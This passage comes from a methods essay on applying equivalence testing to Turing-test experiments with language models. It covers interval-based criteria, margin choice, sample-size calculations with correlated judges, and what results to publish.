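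The method uses two tests, one to rule out a win rate of 40% or less and the other to rule out a win rate of 60% or more. If both succeed, the machine is equivalent to a person within the margin. An easier way to get the same result is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the win rate and check that all of it lies between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

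The next table applies this to some machines that passed under the usual criterion of a win rate not significantly below 50%. For the Finnish games, each undecided verdict counts as half a win.

| Machine and games | Win rate | 90% interval | Shown to be above 40%? | Shown to be between 40% and 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with persona, students | 45% | 37–53% | No | No |
| Llama without persona, online | 47% | 37–57% | No | No |
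| ChatGPT 5.2, Finnish games | 49% | 35–62% | No | No |
| Llama with persona, 15 minutes | 56% | 49–62% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 59% | 53–66% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, five minutes online | 76% | 70–81% | Yes | No |

None of these results shows that the machine is equivalent to a person, even with a fairly generous margin. The evidence for the first four machines is inconclusive. GPT-5 probably does better than 50%, but could be above or below 60%. GPT-4.5 is clearly outside the margin, because it won too often.

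Whether GPT-4.5 should pass depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a machine is "able to pass as human", the test needs only a lower limit, such as that the machine be at most ten points less convincing than a person. GPT-4.5 easily meets that standard. But *Normality and the Turing Test* describes Turing's game as a test of whether judges can distinguish the players, not of whether they misidentify them. A claim that a machine is "indistinguishable" from a person therefore also needs an upper limit on how convincing the machine is, and GPT-4.5 fails by that standard. An experimenter should say beforehand which standard applies.

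### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule sets the margin and that researchers should state their choice prominently and justify it. Drug regulators, for example, accept a copy of a medicine if the 90% confidence interval for a standard comparison with the original lies between 80% and 125%.

A ten-point margin in the imitation game allows judges to be right 60% of the time. That may not matter in a single conversation with a stranger. But if a judge with this accuracy questioned the same two players on 25 separate occasions, and the verdicts were independent, the majority verdict would have about an 85% chance of being right. A claim about long acquaintance therefore needs a smaller margin.

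*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of language models that label data alongside people, sets the margin by how much people ordinarily differ from each other. The imitation game could set its margin in a similar way, using games between two people. But the standard would become easier to meet as people varied more. If people's win rates against each other typically differed from 50% by 20 points, a machine would count as equivalent even if judges caught it in 69% of games.

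Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, does this. The margin is the distance of the win rate from 50%, plus 1.645 standard errors. For Llama's 15-minute games, it is 5.6 + (1.645 × 4.0), or about 12 points. For the Finnish games, it is about 15. Readers can then decide whether 12 points is close enough, and the experimenter can't adjust the margin after seeing the scores.

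### How many games?

For a machine that truly wins half its games, the number of independent games needed is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of error in each test. The 1.282 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that such a machine will pass. The 0.25 is the variance of a result that is equally likely to be a win or a loss. With a margin of 0.10, the test needs about 215 games. This matches Lakens's table, which gives 429 people per group for comparing two groups with a margin of the same relative size, because a single group needs half as many.

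A judge's verdicts aren't independent of each other. If each judge plays four games and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the experimenter needs 1 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3 times as many games, or about 280. The crossed design has four combinations of judge and hidden human, and each needs 280 games. Otherwise a combination in which the machine wins too often could cancel out one in which it wins too rarely.

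| Margin | Independent games | With four games per judge | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 215 | 280 | 1,120 |
| 5 points | 857 | about 1,110 | about 4,460 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of games, because the formula divides by the margin squared. At 15 minutes each, 1,120 games take 560 hours of the judges' and hidden humans' combined time. A five-point margin would take over 2,200 hours.

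These are minimum figures. If games with the same hidden human also have a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.3 to 1.6, and the total for a ten-point margin rises to about 1,380 games. The formula also assumes that the machine's true win rate is exactly 50%. If the true rate is 55%, which is within the margin, the machine has only about a 43% chance of passing with 215 independent games.

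The smaller of these tests is still feasible. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 five-minute games, almost enough to test one machine in all four combinations with a ten-point margin, but they divided the games among six machines. An experimenter who can't run that many games could use a wider margin or test a single combination, but the results would support only a more modest claim.

Ignoring the correlations can change a test's result. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a program that imitates students' work. Seventy-one people gave 852 verdicts on whether samples came from real students or the program, and were right 52.8% of the time. The researchers set a margin of 0.3 on sensitivity, which corresponds to about 56% accuracy for an unbiased judge, and the program passed narrowly.

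However, the standard error in *BEAGLE* matches a calculation that treats all 852 verdicts as independent, although each person gave about 12. If the correctness of any two verdicts by the same person had a correlation of only 0.02, the program would no longer pass.

*WitnessGym* shows how to avoid this. It kept related judgements together when calculating the intervals. The intervals for the two AI judges' accuracy were 49.1–54.2% and 49.6–54.6%, so both results count as equivalent with a margin of five points. Each model made 1,400 paired comparisons, which would be very expensive to collect from people.

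Equivalence testing therefore answers the statistical half of Hayes and Ford's objection by showing how large a difference the experiment has ruled out. It can't rule out that a better judge would have found a difference. To claim that nobody could tell the players apart, an experimenter has to estimate how well an ideal judge would do, which is much harder. Taking the benchmark from the man-woman game, instead of fixing it at 50%, would require still more games.

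### What to publish

Readers can check the result only if they know who took part and under what conditions. Researchers who compare machines with people often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on tests in which AI models answer questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people it came from. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the people.

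Kang and colleagues then showed how much such details can matter. They gave people 960 questions about pictures. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 67% of the time. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. A reader told only that a model had "outperformed humans" wouldn't know which of these scores it had beaten.

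Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, a report should state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also give the human scores, the conditions, the resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. The resources matter especially in the imitation game, because a hidden human who can consult a chatbot is no longer a fair example of a person.

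Kang and colleagues would add how many people answered each question and how far they agreed. For the imitation game, the equivalent is a record of how often each judge was right and how often judges correctly identified each hidden human. An overall accuracy of 50% could mean that judges identified every hidden human about half the time, or that they nearly always identified some and rarely identified others.

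Before the test, the experimenter should publish the margin, the planned number of games and the rules for excluding people. Afterwards, the experimenter should publish the anonymous transcripts. Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, which let Hager and colleagues try other judges on the same games.

### Would so many rules spoil the game?

One objection is that a test with this many rules loses the open-ended questioning that made the imitation game useful. Jones and Bergen point out that most AI benchmarks are narrow and fixed, so a model can do well by memorising answers or learning shortcuts. A judge in the imitation game can ask about anything and follow up on weak answers. If the experimenter standardised the questions as well, a programmer could prepare for them, like the town in Dennett's example that buys one orchestra and one Rembrandt because they are on the list of criteria.

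The protocol fixes the people and the conditions but lets judges choose their own questions. This freedom doesn't spoil the statistics, because a judge who thinks of better questions has a higher *u* in the model, and the experimenter can measure how much *u* varies between judges. Standard questions would remove some of that variation, but also much of the skill that the test depends on.

The separation isn't perfect, because conditions limit questions too. With a 300-character limit, a judge can't paste in a long poem and ask what is wrong with the last verse. Fifteen minutes is too short for French's list, and the rule against playing with friends excludes questions about shared memories. An experimenter should be able to defend each restriction by naming an irrelevant clue or an unfair advantage that it removes. The rule about friends is easy to defend this way, but the length limit is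 harder to justify, and a more generous one would probably be better.

Detailed rules can also help a programmer prepare. A programmer who knows that all the hidden humans will be Finnish students can write a persona to match. This is acceptable if the claim is about Finnish students, but the programmer shouldn't be able to study the actual people. The experimenter can prevent that by requiring the final prompt before recruiting anyone.

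Fixed conditions also make it possible to study how judges' free questions change over time. Hayes and Ford expect judges to keep finding new signs of a machine, so the game has no "stable endpoint". An experimenter could test the same downloadable model under the same rules every year, with new judges and hidden humans from the same populations. If the model's win rate fell from 55% to 40%, the cause would be a change in the people, and the transcripts would show whether the judges had started asking better questions.
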